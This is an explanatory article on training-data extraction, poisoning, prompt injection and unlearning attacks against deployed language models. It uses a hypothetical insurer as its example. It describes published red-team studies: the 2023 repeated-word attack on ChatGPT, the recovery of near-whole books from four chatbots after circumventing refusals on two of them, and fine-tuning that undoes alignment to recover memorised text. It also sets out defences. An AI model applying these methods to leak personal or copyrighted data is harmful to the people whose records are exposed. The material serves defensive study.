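# Attacks that extract or remove a deployed model's data, and the risks to its integrity and availability

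## What a deployed model holds and what an attacker can do to it

A deployed model is a trained AI model in use. People use it through an app or a programming interface (API), or they download its weights (the numbers set during training) and run it themselves. Language models keep traces of the text they learned from, and the software around them holds company documents, standing instructions and records of conversations. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning systems. The first attacks that corrupted training data date from 2006 and targeted software that generated signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008. In 2020 researchers recovered hundreds of verbatim training texts from GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2019.

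An invented insurer illustrates the consequences. Its website has an assistant that answers customers' questions about cover and claims. The insurer licenses the assistant's language model from a provider, the organisation that trains or hosts a model and controls changes to it. The insurer has fine-tuned the model on several years of claims files, meaning it trained the existing model further on that smaller, specialised dataset. It has also linked the assistant to a store of current policy documents.

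### Where the data sits

Most of what the assistant holds is in the pretrained weights, which the provider trained on a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The insurer chose none of that text and probably cannot inspect it, but its assistant may reproduce parts of it.

Fine-tuning adds the insurer's own material to the model. It can change every weight, but low-rank adaptation (LoRA) uses fewer computing resources by freezing the pretrained weights and training a small add-on file called an adapter. *S-LoRA* (2023), a paper on running many adapters at once, gives the adapted matrix as W′ = W + AB, where W is one of the model's weight matrices, with h rows and d columns, A has h rows and r columns, and B has r rows and d columns. The rank, r, is small. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million entries, while its rank-16 adapter has 131,072, under one per cent as many.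 *Prune the Leaky Neurons* (2026) notes that several adapters can share one frozen base model, so the insurer's adapter may run on the same base as those of other firms.

These files are small but can hold a lot of text. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports that adapters on Qwen2.5, a model with public weights, stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per trainable weight. At 2 bits, a rank-16 adapter on a model with 7 billion weights could hold about 10 megabytes of incompressible data, or over three thousand pages at 3,000 characters a page. This estimates capacity after long training, and ordinary fine-tuning may store much less.

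How much the adapter keeps depends partly on settings that the insurer's engineers choose, including its rank and the training method. The closest published parallel to claims files is an experiment with medical records in *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025). The fine-tuned model, Llama 3.2 3B, memorised virtually none of the records at rank 4 but almost half at rank 1024 with duplicated records. Higher ranks did not necessarily improve accuracy. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (Wang and Li, 2025) also found much less memorisation with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. In the adapter-capacity experiments, supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example texts, stored most of the bits of planted secrets, while GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards good answers, stored none. An insurer that trains on the text of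 its files is using the leakier method, and studies cited in *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) found that fine-tuning can increase the extraction of personal details compared with the pretrained model.

The policy documents are kept outside the weights, in a retrieval store. Software splits each document into passages and computes an embedding for each passage, which is a list of numbers that represents the text. Passages on similar subjects get similar embeddings. When a customer asks whether her policy covers a burst pipe, the system computes an embedding of the question, finds the passages with the most similar embeddings, and adds them to the prompt, the text that the model receives. The insurer can correct or delete a document in the store directly, as long as it also updates or deletes the document's embeddings. It has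 no comparable way to find and delete a sentence in the weights.

The prompt also contains the system prompt, in which the insurer sets out how the assistant should behave, and the conversation so far, including anything the customer has typed about an accident or an illness. The model receives all of this as one stream, without separate channels for data and instructions. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separation (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Finally, there are logs, which are ordinary records on ordinary servers. If the insurer or the provider later trains on them, their contents can pass into the weights as well.

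### How a sequence comes to be memorised

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Given the beginning of a text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that came next. For a text of tokens x₁ to xₙ, training minimises the sum of −log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) over all positions i. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that a model would score best on this objective by memorising how every beginning in its training set continues. In practice, there is too much text for a model to memorise most sequences, but it still memorises some.

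The probability a model assigns to a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on those before it. If a model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of one half, which is already good guessing, the sequence has a probability of about one in 10¹⁵. At 0.99 per token, the probability is about 60 per cent. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) describes memorisation as the model assigning an unusually high probability to a specific training sequence, which indicates that the weights encode information about it. Extraction is narrower and means getting the model to reproduce the memorised sequence in its output. A model may have memorised a text that no prompt reliably brings out, so a failed extraction does not rule out memorisation. A successful reproduction proves memorisation only if the text was not easy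 to predict anyway.

The 2020 experiment on GPT-2 showed that a model without obvious flaws can leak its training data. Carlini and colleagues generated 600,000 samples, used statistical filters to pick out 1,800 candidates, and confirmed that 604 of them were memorised training text. These included one person's name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. OpenAI had removed duplicate pages from the training data, and the model's average loss on training text was only about 10 per cent below its loss on unseen text. The prevailing view had been that such a model would not leak, but a minority of sequences had abnormally high probability, which the average did not show. Some of the recovered text had since disappeared from the web pages it came from but remained in the model.

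A model is more likely to reproduce a passage from its training data if the passage is repeated there or the model is large. Each repeat moves the weights towards the same continuation, and a larger model has more capacity for detail that is of no use elsewhere. One document in GPT-2's training data contained a list of Reddit links, some repeated many times. The largest version of the model, with 1.5 billion weights, reproduced every link that occurred 33 times or more. The medium version reproduced half of the links. The smallest reproduced none until the researchers supplied part of the link, and then it completed only one, which had occurred 359 times.

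Two years later Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, measured the effect across the GPT-Neo models, whose training set is public. They gave each model the beginning of a training passage and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly. A tenfold increase in model size added 19 percentage points to the share of exact completions. That share is a poor guide to training data in general, because the researchers deliberately over-sampled repeated passages. The comparison with GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on different data, is more informative. GPT-2 completed about 6 per cent of the same passages, against 40 per cent for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Longer prompts also raised the share, which for the largest model went from 33 per cent with 50 tokens of context to 65 per cent with 450. For the insurer, this means that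 somebody who already has the first page of a claimant's letter may be the person best placed to recover the rest.

The link between size and memorisation has held within families of newer models. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, compared 20 models from six families with known training data. Within a family, memorisation rates rose roughly with the logarithm of model size. Between families, they differed by up to a factor of 100, with the code model StarCoder highest at nearly 10 per cent of sampled sequences. OLMo 3 is more capable than its predecessor, OLMo 2, but had a lower rate at the same sizes, which the researchers attributed to its larger training corpus. A buyer therefore cannot judge the risk from a model's size or general ability. The pretraining trends also do not fully carry over to the insurer's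 adapter, since Wang and Li found that model scale and duplication did not have the same influence under LoRA.

### What an attacker can reach

In security research, an attacker with black-box access can only query a model, while one with white-box access can read its weights and internal states. Vassilev and colleagues define the terms by what the attacker knows. Their white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, and their black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond how to use it. NIST calls the many cases in between grey-box.

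Some query interfaces return only text, while others also return token probabilities, which the 2020 attack on GPT-2 used to rank its samples. A customer of the insurer has black-box access that returns only text. An engineer at the provider may have white-box access. If the licensed model's weights are public, an outsider can study the base model freely and lacks only the adapter, the store and the prompts.

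An attacker may also be able to add text to the training data, alter a document that the system will retrieve, or modify the weights. Each of these allows attacks that read access alone does not. For example, a repair firm whose invoices end up in the claims files can add text to the insurer's fine-tuning data without having access to its computers.

### Reading, changing and stopping

Information security conventionally distinguishes three properties that an attack can violate. Confidentiality means that only authorised people see the data. Integrity means that no unauthorised party has corrupted the system's knowledge or outputs. Availability means that the service answers when needed, at usable speed and cost. The NIST taxonomy follows this division but calls the first property "privacy", which covers both leaks of training data and theft of details about the model itself. For generative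 AI it adds a fourth class, misuse, in which a user gets round restrictions to obtain harmful output. Misuse concerns how people use a model, rather than attacks on its data or service.

Reading data is an attack on confidentiality. It could expose the insurer's system prompt and its claimants' medical details, addresses and settlement sums. Without extracting any text, an attacker can also use membership inference to work out whether a given record was in the training data. If that data consists of injury claims, a positive answer about a named person reveals that she made one. Microsoft's security guidance *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) covers both risks in its design-review questions, which include what follows if somebody recovers the training data and whether the model allows inferences about an individual's membership of a group.

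Changing what the model says violates integrity. An attacker can do this by poisoning the training data, which means placing chosen material in it, or by planting a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Suppose the assistant tells customers that a household policy covers flood damage when it does not. The insurer must then either pay claims that its premiums did not account for or dispute what its own assistant said. It may not notice the problem for months, because a fluent wrong answer produces no error message. The Microsoft guidance includes a question for reviewers about how they would find out in that situation.

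An attacker violates availability by stopping the service or making it too slow or expensive to use. This would harm the insurer most after a storm, when thousands of customers report damage on the same day and would have to telephone instead. If the provider charges by the token, an attacker can also run up the bill by provoking very long outputs, while the assistant appears to work normally.

One technique can serve several of these aims, so Vassilev and colleagues list some attacks more than once. Data poisoning appears under availability and integrity, and backdoor poisoning appears under integrity and privacy. Indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material that the system will retrieve, appears under all three. One doctored document in the insurer's policy store could make the system give false answers about cover, leak details from a customer's conversation,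 or run needless computation, depending on its hidden instructions. A defence against one kind of loss may do nothing to prevent the others, even when the attacker gets in the same way.

### Removing data

The fourth aim is to have data removed from a model. The NIST taxonomy fits this aim less well, since its index doesn't list removal as an attack. Vassilev and colleagues discuss unlearning as a defence that lets people have their data taken out of a trained model, but an attacker can also exploit a procedure that alters a model on request.

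*Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026), which argues against loose use of the term "unlearning", defines it strictly. Let D be the training data, F the forget set (the part of D that a request covers), and R the retain set (the rest of D). Exact unlearning turns the model trained on D into one statistically indistinguishable from a model trained from scratch on R alone. The definition compares probability distributions because training involves chance, so two runs on the same data give different weights. Approximate unlearning allows the two distributions to differ up to a stated tolerance. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls exact unlearning computationally infeasible for large models, which leaves approximate unlearning as the only option at that scale.

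The standard excludes much of what is called unlearning. If a claimant asks the insurer to delete her file, an output filter that blocks any mention of her would pass a test made up of questions about her, but it would leave the weights unchanged. Blocking every mention is also the wrong target. A model retrained without her file might still complete parts of her letter correctly, because claims letters resemble one another. Yoon and colleagues stress that a blanket refusal can score better on common tests than the retrained model would, while behaving differently from it.

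An attacker can exploit the side effects of a deletion request. If an approximate method also worsens the model's performance on the retain set, a well-chosen request can make the insurer's assistant worse at handling subsidence claims, for example, which is a loss of integrity. If each request takes the provider hours of computation, a flood of them threatens availability and could delay the insurer's service. Anyone who can query the model before and after the change may also learn something about the removed data, which could expose the claimant whom the deletion was meant to protect.

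## Extracting whole books from four commercial chatbots

Companies that sell chatbots give their models further training, called alignment, to make them answer as helpful assistants and decline some requests. GPT-2 had no such training. In 2023 researchers tested whether alignment also stops a model from reproducing memorised text, and found that it mostly hid what the model had memorised. Two years later another team recovered nearly the whole of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from a commercial model.

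### The ChatGPT attack of 2023

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues began with nine open models whose training data anyone can search. They generated a billion tokens from each, without using the training data to write their prompts, and looked for runs of 50 tokens that also occurred in that data. They chose that length by comparing new articles with an older training set. Apart from direct quotations, the longest shared run was 25 tokens, which they doubled to be safe.

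Nasr and colleagues extracted between about 365,000 and 2.9 million different sequences, depending on the model. The 2020 attack on GPT-2 had confirmed about 600 texts. Most of the gap came from how the two teams checked their results. Extraction had already been working far better than anyone could verify, because the earlier team had to search the web by hand, while Nasr and colleagues could look up every sequence in an index.

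The same approach extracted almost no training data from gpt-3.5-turbo, the ChatGPT model the researchers tested. They then found a repetitive request that made the model abandon its assistant style and produce ordinary web text, in which training data appeared 150 times as often. OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so they compared the output with nine terabytes of public web text. With $200 of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 different training examples, and they estimated that a larger budget would yield over ten times as many.

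Schneier on Security's *Extracting GPT's Training Data* (2023) quotes the researchers as saying that, in their strongest setting, over five per cent of ChatGPT's output consisted of 50-token runs copied word for word from its training data. One example contained a real email address and phone number. According to Dark Reading's *Simple Hacking Technique Can Extract ChatGPT Training Data*, the recovered text included personal information on dozens of people, passages from books, bitcoin addresses and program code. The attackers could not choose whose details they got, and sorted the output afterwards.

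The researchers notified OpenAI on 30 August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. 404 Media reported in *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words 'Forever' Is Now a Terms of Service Violation* that ChatGPT had begun to flag requests to repeat a word forever as a breach of its rules. OpenAI also started filtering prompts that contained repeated single tokens, according to *Bye Bye Bye*, an article by Dropbox engineers. Both measures addressed only one way of prompting the model and removed nothing from its weights.

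### How the book experiment worked

The longest exact passage extracted from ChatGPT in 2023 was slightly over 4,000 characters, or a page or two of print. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract whole books. They tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They had the same black-box access as any paying customer, which returned only text.

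The procedure had two phases. In the first, the researchers gave the model the beginning of a short opening passage, usually the book's first sentence or two, and asked it to continue. If an unbroken run of matching words covered at least 60 per cent of the rest of the passage, they moved to the second phase and repeatedly asked the model to continue. They stopped when it refused, when it wrote something like "THE END", or when they reached their limit on requests. They supplied no more of the book after the opening, so everything they later counted had come from the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the opening request directly, but the researchers had to circumvent the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

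The researchers tried to extract thirteen books. Eleven are in copyright in the United States, including *1984*, *The Hobbit* and *The Da Vinci Code*, and two, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, are in the public domain. Most were picked because earlier work had found that Llama 3.1 70B, a model with public weights, had memorised them heavily. The sample is therefore a poor guide to how much of an average book a model has memorised.

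As a control, they added *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published on 31 July 2025, long after the four models' training data ends. None of the models passed the first phase with it. They also all failed with *The Duchess War*, a 2012 book that is in Books3, a collection of pirated books that circulates as training data. Failing the first phase therefore doesn't prove that a book was missing from the training data.

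### Near-verbatim recall

A model that writes out a long text from memory makes small slips, so an exact comparison of whole chapters would fail at the first changed word. A loose comparison has the opposite fault, because any two English novels share thousands of short phrases. Ahmed and colleagues designed a measure, near-verbatim recall, that tolerates slips inside long passages and ignores short matches:

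near-verbatim recall = matched words in long blocks ÷ words in the book

To find the long blocks, a program first lists the runs of words that occur in the same order in the book and in the model's output. It joins neighbouring runs if no more than two words separate them, and drops any block that is still shorter than 20 words. It then joins the remaining blocks across gaps of up to ten words, and drops any shorter than 100 words. The words inside the gaps never count as matched. The gaps must also be of similar length in both texts, so that the program does not join unrelated passages.

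Suppose a model's output contains a run of 2,890 words that exactly matches a hypothetical 10,000-word novel. Elsewhere, the output matches for 60 words, gets one word wrong, and then matches for another 50. It also contains two isolated matches, one of 90 words and one of 15. The program joins the 60-word and 50-word runs into a block of 110 matched words and keeps it. It drops the 15-word run at the first cut and the 90-word run at the second. The total is 2,890 + 110 = 3,000 words, so the recall is 3,000 ÷ 10,000, or 30 per cent.

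The 105 dropped words might well be memorised too. The researchers accepted such omissions because they had no access to the training data and wanted each counted block to be too long to match by coincidence. The measure can also miss passages that the model reproduces out of order. Imitation doesn't count either, so GPT-4.1 scored zero for a continuation of *A Game of Thrones* that had the right characters in roughly the right scene.

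### What the four models reproduced

The results for the first Harry Potter book were as follows. The costs cover the second phase only.

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Cost | Requests to continue | Longest block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 | 480 | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 | 171 | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 | 52 | 6,337 words |
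| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 | 31 | 821 words |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced more than 94 per cent of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most of the other runs recovered 10 per cent or less. A low percentage can still be a lot of text. The 1.3 per cent of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 reproduced is about 3,700 words.

GPT-4.1's score mostly reflects its refusal to continue past the end of the first chapter, by which point the researchers had extracted about 3,200 words. They got more of the text when they restarted from the first sentence of each chapter and retried after refusals. Because that variant uses more of the real book and takes more effort, its results do not belong in the same table, but they do show that the refusal after chapter one did not mean the later chapters were missing from the weights.

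The table can't be used to rank the models, because Ahmed and colleagues adjusted the settings for each one to get as much text as they could, reported mostly the best single run, and circumvented safeguards on only two of the four. They decline to call any of the models safer than the rest. All four have since been superseded, and these figures can't be assumed to apply to their successors, which have different training data and safeguards.

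The researchers notified the four companies on 9 September 2025, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By 29 November Anthropic no longer offered the Claude 3.7 Sonnet series in its Claude app. On 9 December, when the 90-day waiting period ended, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

At $120, extracting Harry Potter costs far more than buying the paperback, so the experiment is mainly useful as evidence of how much continuous text a commercial model can hold and how little the surrounding safeguards may do to prevent its extraction. It is weaker evidence about private records, because a famous novel exists online in many copies and is widely quoted, while a letter to an insurer may have appeared in the training data only once. An attacker trying to extract the letter would also need to know how it begins.

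### Reopening a model by fine-tuning it

The book experiment tested models as their providers serve them. Several providers also let customers fine-tune a model, which can weaken the protection that refusals give. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the ChatGPT work, presents two attacks that undo alignment and reports recovering thousands of training examples. One attack fine-tunes a chatbot so that it goes back to plain text completion.

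In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (March 2026), Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose in the style of a named author. This task looks harmless and is roughly what a commercial writing assistant does. They then gave the models summaries of passages from other books, with no opening lines to continue. In tests on 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors, the fine-tuned models reproduced up to 85 to 90 per cent of some books, including unbroken passages of more than 460 words.

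Models fine-tuned on one author's books could also reproduce text from other authors' books. In one arm of the study, the researchers fine-tuned the models only on novels by Haruki Murakami and tested them on 51 books by 32 other authors, from Stephen King to Yuval Noah Harari. Average coverage was 48.5 per cent, compared with 35.2 per cent when they fine-tuned and tested on different books by the same author. The models could not have learned the test books during fine-tuning, so either the text was already in the weights or the measure was picking up something other than memorisation.

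That second possibility matters because the measure is much looser than near-verbatim recall. After removing phrases that the summary had supplied, the program counts a word of the book as covered if it falls in a matching run of five or more words in any of 100 attempts per passage. Five-word runs are often ordinary English. In the Murakami arm, 76.6 per cent of the covered words lay in runs of five to nine words. Only 5.6 per cent, or roughly 3 per cent of all the words in the books, lay in runs of 50 or more. Some books were far above the average, though. In runs of at least 50 words, GPT-4o reproduced 68.9 per cent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 43.6 per cent of *The Hunger Games*.

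Liu and colleagues ran several controls. GPT-4o without their fine-tuning averaged 7.4 per cent coverage and never matched a test book for more than 26 words in a row. Comparing the fine-tuned models' output with unrelated books gave 11.1 per cent, a rough baseline for chance matches. To see whether the training task was responsible, they fine-tuned on different texts and tested the resulting models on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. Training on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels worked about as well as training on Murakami, but training on machine-written stories produced almost no long passages. The researchers' explanation is that Woolf's novels were almost certainly in the original training data, and that fine-tuning on familiar material restores a model's access to what it stored.

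A further comparison used Llama 3.1 405B, for which Meta has released weights from before and after alignment. Coverage reached 92 per cent in the unaligned model, fell to 10 to 25 per cent after alignment, and rose to 50 to 80 per cent after the researchers fine-tuned the aligned model on Murakami. This is the clearest evidence in either book study that alignment suppressed the text without erasing it.

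Cooper and colleagues, whose lead author was also one of the two lead authors of the experiment on the four chatbots, have criticized the study. They say that it and three other papers overstate extraction by counting very short sequences or by using prompts that leak the target text. They do not specify which fault applies to which paper, but they later repeat the complaint about short matches against all four papers. They ask for a matched comparison, in which the same procedure runs on similar text that the model cannot have seen.

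An appendix by Liu and colleagues addresses the leak without naming a critic. On average, their summaries contained 57 per cent of a passage's proper names and 20 per cent of its other substantial words, so the prompts revealed a good deal. If that explained the results, more revealing summaries should have produced longer copies. Across 73,170 combinations of passage and model, the correlation between overlap and the longest copied run never exceeded 0.09 in either direction. This is a good answer to the charge that the summaries supplied the long passages, but it does not answer the complaint about short ones. The 11.1 per cent floor comes from pairs of unrelated books, whereas a summary shares names, events and their order with its own book. A novel published after the models' training would have been a closer comparison.

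The long passages are therefore the study's most reliable evidence. DeepSeek-V3.1 produced 400 consecutive words of a Joan Didion essay from a summary, which is too long a match to be luck. The headline coverage figures probably include some ordinary phrasing that any competent writer or model would produce from the same summary. They also aren't comparable with Claude's 95.8 per cent, which counts only blocks of 100 words or more.

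A business that fine-tunes a licensed model risks weakening the provider's protections even when nobody is attacking. The insurer's engineers might do this by training the model on well-written material to improve its letters. If the assistant then prints pages of somebody's book, a court may ask who is responsible. The study did not test claims files, which are a different kind of text from novels, but the earlier findings on fine-tuning and personal details suggest a similar risk.

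### Defences against extraction from weights

Refusals are the easiest defence to deploy, and they work well against people who aren't trying to get around them. A customer who asks an aligned chatbot for a chapter of a novel will usually get a summary or a refusal. But refusals failed in several ways in the experiments. The 2023 request bypassed them, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 did not refuse the opening request, and fine-tuning made refusals much less effective. GPT-4.1's refusals were the most effective among the four chatbots, but they were inconsistent from one attempt to the next.

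An output filter is a separate program that checks what the model has written before the user sees it. Google runs one for Gemini that looks for recited text. It interrupted some of the runs by Ahmed and colleagues, but they were able to continue. In the fine-tuning study, it often returned an empty answer and the title of the book it had recognised, and Liu and colleagues attribute some of Gemini's lower scores to it. Unlike refusals, the filter runs outside the model, so fine-tuning cannot remove it.

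Filters can only detect text that somebody has supplied to them, in full or as some kind of fingerprint. Supplying the text is feasible for published books, but to filter personal data the insurer would have to keep an index of its claimants' details next to a public chatbot, and protect that index as well. A filter that looks for exact copies will also miss a passage with a few words changed, and a filter on the provider's servers cannot protect a model that people download and run themselves.

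Providers could also watch for long runs of requests to continue the same text. Recovering the Harry Potter book took between 52 and 480 such requests in a row on the three models that produced most of it, which would be unusual for a customer using an insurance company's chatbot. The insurer could easily cap the length of a conversation, but this would be harder for a company that sells a tool for novelists. An attacker could also spread the requests over many accounts.

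The remaining defences act on training. One is deduplication, which removes repeated text from the training data because models memorise repeated passages most readily. It made no useful difference when Nasr and colleagues tested two sizes of a model called Pythia, each in an ordinary version and one trained on deduplicated data. They extracted 1.28 million different sequences from the larger ordinary model and 1.31 million from its deduplicated version. For the smaller model, the figures were 811,000 and 838,000.

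More (2024), in *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks*, studied an attacker who combines results from different prompts, model sizes and stages of training, since each yields somewhat different text. Combining them increased the amount extracted by up to a factor of two, and the increase was the same when the developers had deduplicated the data. Carlini and colleagues had earlier found that each passage they recovered from GPT-2 came from only one document, although some passages were repeated within it.

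Deduplication falls short partly because copies are rarely identical. Removing a second file of *The Hunger Games* still leaves the reviews, fan pages and study guides that quote it. In the fine-tuning study, the models tended to reproduce more of the books that had more ratings on the reader site Goodreads (a rank correlation of 0.70). Deduplication probably helps more with a small private dataset, where an engineer can find the letter that somebody scanned five times. It is therefore still worth doing for the insurer's claims files.

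Differentially private training is the only defence here with a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much any single record can change the trained model. In the usual method, the software computes each example's effect on the weights separately, cuts it down if it exceeds a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total. Let M be the training procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible trained models,

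P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here ε sets how far the two probabilities can differ, and δ is a very small allowance for exceptions. Suppose that a model trained without a claimant's letter would still produce her settlement sum by chance with a probability of one in a million. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, training on the letter can multiply that probability by at most e, to about 2.7 in a million. Because the limit applies to the weights themselves, it holds for every prompt and every later attack, including those not yet invented, even after fine-tuning on other data.

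The guarantee weakens quickly with repetition. If the same letter is in the data ten times and the procedure treats each copy as a separate record, the factor grows from e to e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the bound rises from 2.7 in a million to roughly 2 per cent. A novel that occurs hundreds of times gets practically no protection. An engineer can treat all of one claimant's documents as a single record, which restores the guarantee for her but requires more noise. Adding noise reduces accuracy, especially on rare cases, and handling examples separately slows training. None of the experiments above measured how well a model trained this way would have resisted extraction.

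The insurer's options depend on whose data is at stake. It cannot retrain the licensed base model, so it relies on the provider's refusals and filters to protect the books and web pages that model was trained on, and it can ask what tests the provider has run. It controls its own fine-tuning, so it can remove names and duplicates from the claims files, train with differential privacy if the loss of accuracy is tolerable, or leave the files out and let staff look them up in a separate system with access controls. Nasr and colleagues advised developers in 2023 not to train and deploy language models for privacy-sensitive uses "without extreme safeguards", and a public website that answers questions about injury claims is such a use.

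## Testing whether a reproduced text was memorised

The experiment on the four commercial chatbots counted only long passages, which a model is very unlikely to produce by chance. Shorter matches are harder to interpret, because a capable model may complete a training sentence correctly if the sentence is predictable or the prompt already contains it. For example, if the insurer's assistant writes that a claims handler will reply within ten working days, and the same sentence occurs in the claims files, one cannot tell from the match alone whether the model learned it there.

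Cooper and colleagues illustrate the problem with a deliberately useless extraction method. They asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct, a chat model with public training data, to repeat the openings of 6,000 Wikipedia entries word for word. Half the entries were in the training data, and half dated from after the training cutoff. The model copied 70.1 per cent of the training texts and 70.6 per cent of the others, a difference within sampling error. A researcher who tested only the training texts could have wrongly reported extracting more than 2,000 of them.

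Published tests for memorisation can give false positives. In one, a program searches for a prompt that makes the model output a chosen sentence, which counts as memorised if the prompt is shorter than the sentence itself. Under a somewhat relaxed criterion, this test classed a famous line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky as memorised by Llama 2 13B. It did the same for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. The model cannot have memorised Brunson's remark, so the test cannot show that it memorised Gretzky's line, although it may well have.

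### Comparing a text with others the model never saw

The test proposed by Cooper and colleagues starts from the probability that the model will generate a given text after a given prompt, which is the product of the text's token probabilities. Anyone who can read the token probabilities can compute this probability in a single pass, without generating any text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. Given the start of a passage, Llama 1 13B had a probability of 0.1431, or about one in seven, of continuing it exactly. The usual extraction test missed this passage because it always takes the most probable next token, which led to slightly different wording.

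A high probability may still mean only that the text is easy to predict. The investigator therefore needs controls, which are texts of the same source, format and length that the model never saw, and must score them in exactly the same way. Cooper and colleagues turn this matched comparison into a conformal test, a statistical method that ranks a new item among known ones. With N controls, the p-value is

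p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the text) ÷ (N + 1)

Suppose an auditor tests a letter from the insurer's claims files against 99 controls, which are similar letters that the insurer never used for training. If three of the controls score at least as high as the letter, p is (1 + 3) ÷ 100, or 0.04. If none do, p is 0.01. If the model had never seen the letter either, the letter would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it would come in the top four at most 4 per cent of the time. An auditor who accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false claim can call the letter memorised if it scores above the fifth-highest control. The lowest risk the auditor can reach with 99 controls is 1 per cent, and reaching 0.1 per cent takes at least 999 controls.

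This test gives the right answer for the "repeat after me" prompt without needing a special rule. The controls score as high as the training texts, so the threshold is also high and no text counts as memorised.

The guarantee depends on neither the controls nor close copies of them having been in the training data. A control that fails this condition tends to score high, which raises the threshold and hides real memorisation. In the Wikipedia experiment described below, 12 of the 5,000 controls contained training text. Removing them raised the measured memorisation rate at the strictest setting from 0.44 to 3.06 per cent.

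The controls must also match the candidate in everything else that affects the score. A mismatch is more dangerous than a contaminated control because it can produce false accusations. If the auditor compared a standard acknowledgement letter with 99 unusual ones, the standard letter would look memorised simply because it is easier to predict.

Even with good controls, the guarantee applies to each text separately, so an auditor who tests 1,000 unseen letters at the 1 per cent level should expect about ten false alarms. The guaranteed risk of a false alarm is also an average over possible sets of controls. With 5,000 controls and a nominal risk of 0.1 per cent, the true risk is above 0.1 per cent for 44 per cent of possible sets, but below 0.18 per cent for 95 per cent of them.

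A model may have memorised a text even if the text fails the test. The test limits only false positives, and the model might assign the text a much higher probability under another prompt. The insurer therefore cannot use a failed test to assure a claimant that the model retains nothing of her letter.

### Short and long endings on Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to the base version of OLMo 2 32B, which has had no chat training. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and the training cutoff in December 2023, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and had it produce either the next 10 or 50.

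| | 10-token endings | 50-token endings |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages completed exactly | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive rate, from the controls | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Probability a text must exceed at a 0.1% false-positive rate | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Training passages above that probability, minus the false-positive rate | 1.06% | 2.64% |

For 10-token endings, the false-positive rate is about 24 per cent of the apparent extraction rate (1.84 ÷ 7.54). An experiment on training data alone would have counted all 7.54 per cent as memorised. The comparison does not show which completed passages are false positives. For 50-token endings, the 0.04 per cent comes from a single control, which turned out to contain training text.

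The lower half of the table uses generation probabilities instead of exact completions. Unseen passages often have highly predictable 10-token endings, so the model must be almost certain to generate one before it counts as evidence. Few unseen passages have predictable 50-token endings, so a probability of about one in 100,000 is enough for those. The longer endings produce far fewer exact completions but more evidence of memorisation. This result supports the complaint about five-word matches in the fine-tuning study of novels.

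Some researchers argue that extraction is poor evidence of memorisation because models can complete texts that were not in their training data. Cooper and colleagues reply that the studies behind this argument did not remove near-copies of training text from the material they treated as unseen. A model that completes a near-copy may have memorised the original.

### Memorised text that no attacker could sample

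For whole books, the researchers instead paired four books from Books3, which Meta had used to train Llama 3.1, with newer books by the same authors. *The Hunger Games*, for example, was paired with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, published in 2025. They divided each book into overlapping windows and computed the probability of every 50-token passage given the 50 tokens before it. The highest probability in the newer book became the threshold for the older one. They first had to remove quotations from the newer books, such as the lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" in *Sunrise on the Reaping*. Because the windows overlap and are not a random sample, this method gives no certified false-positive rate.

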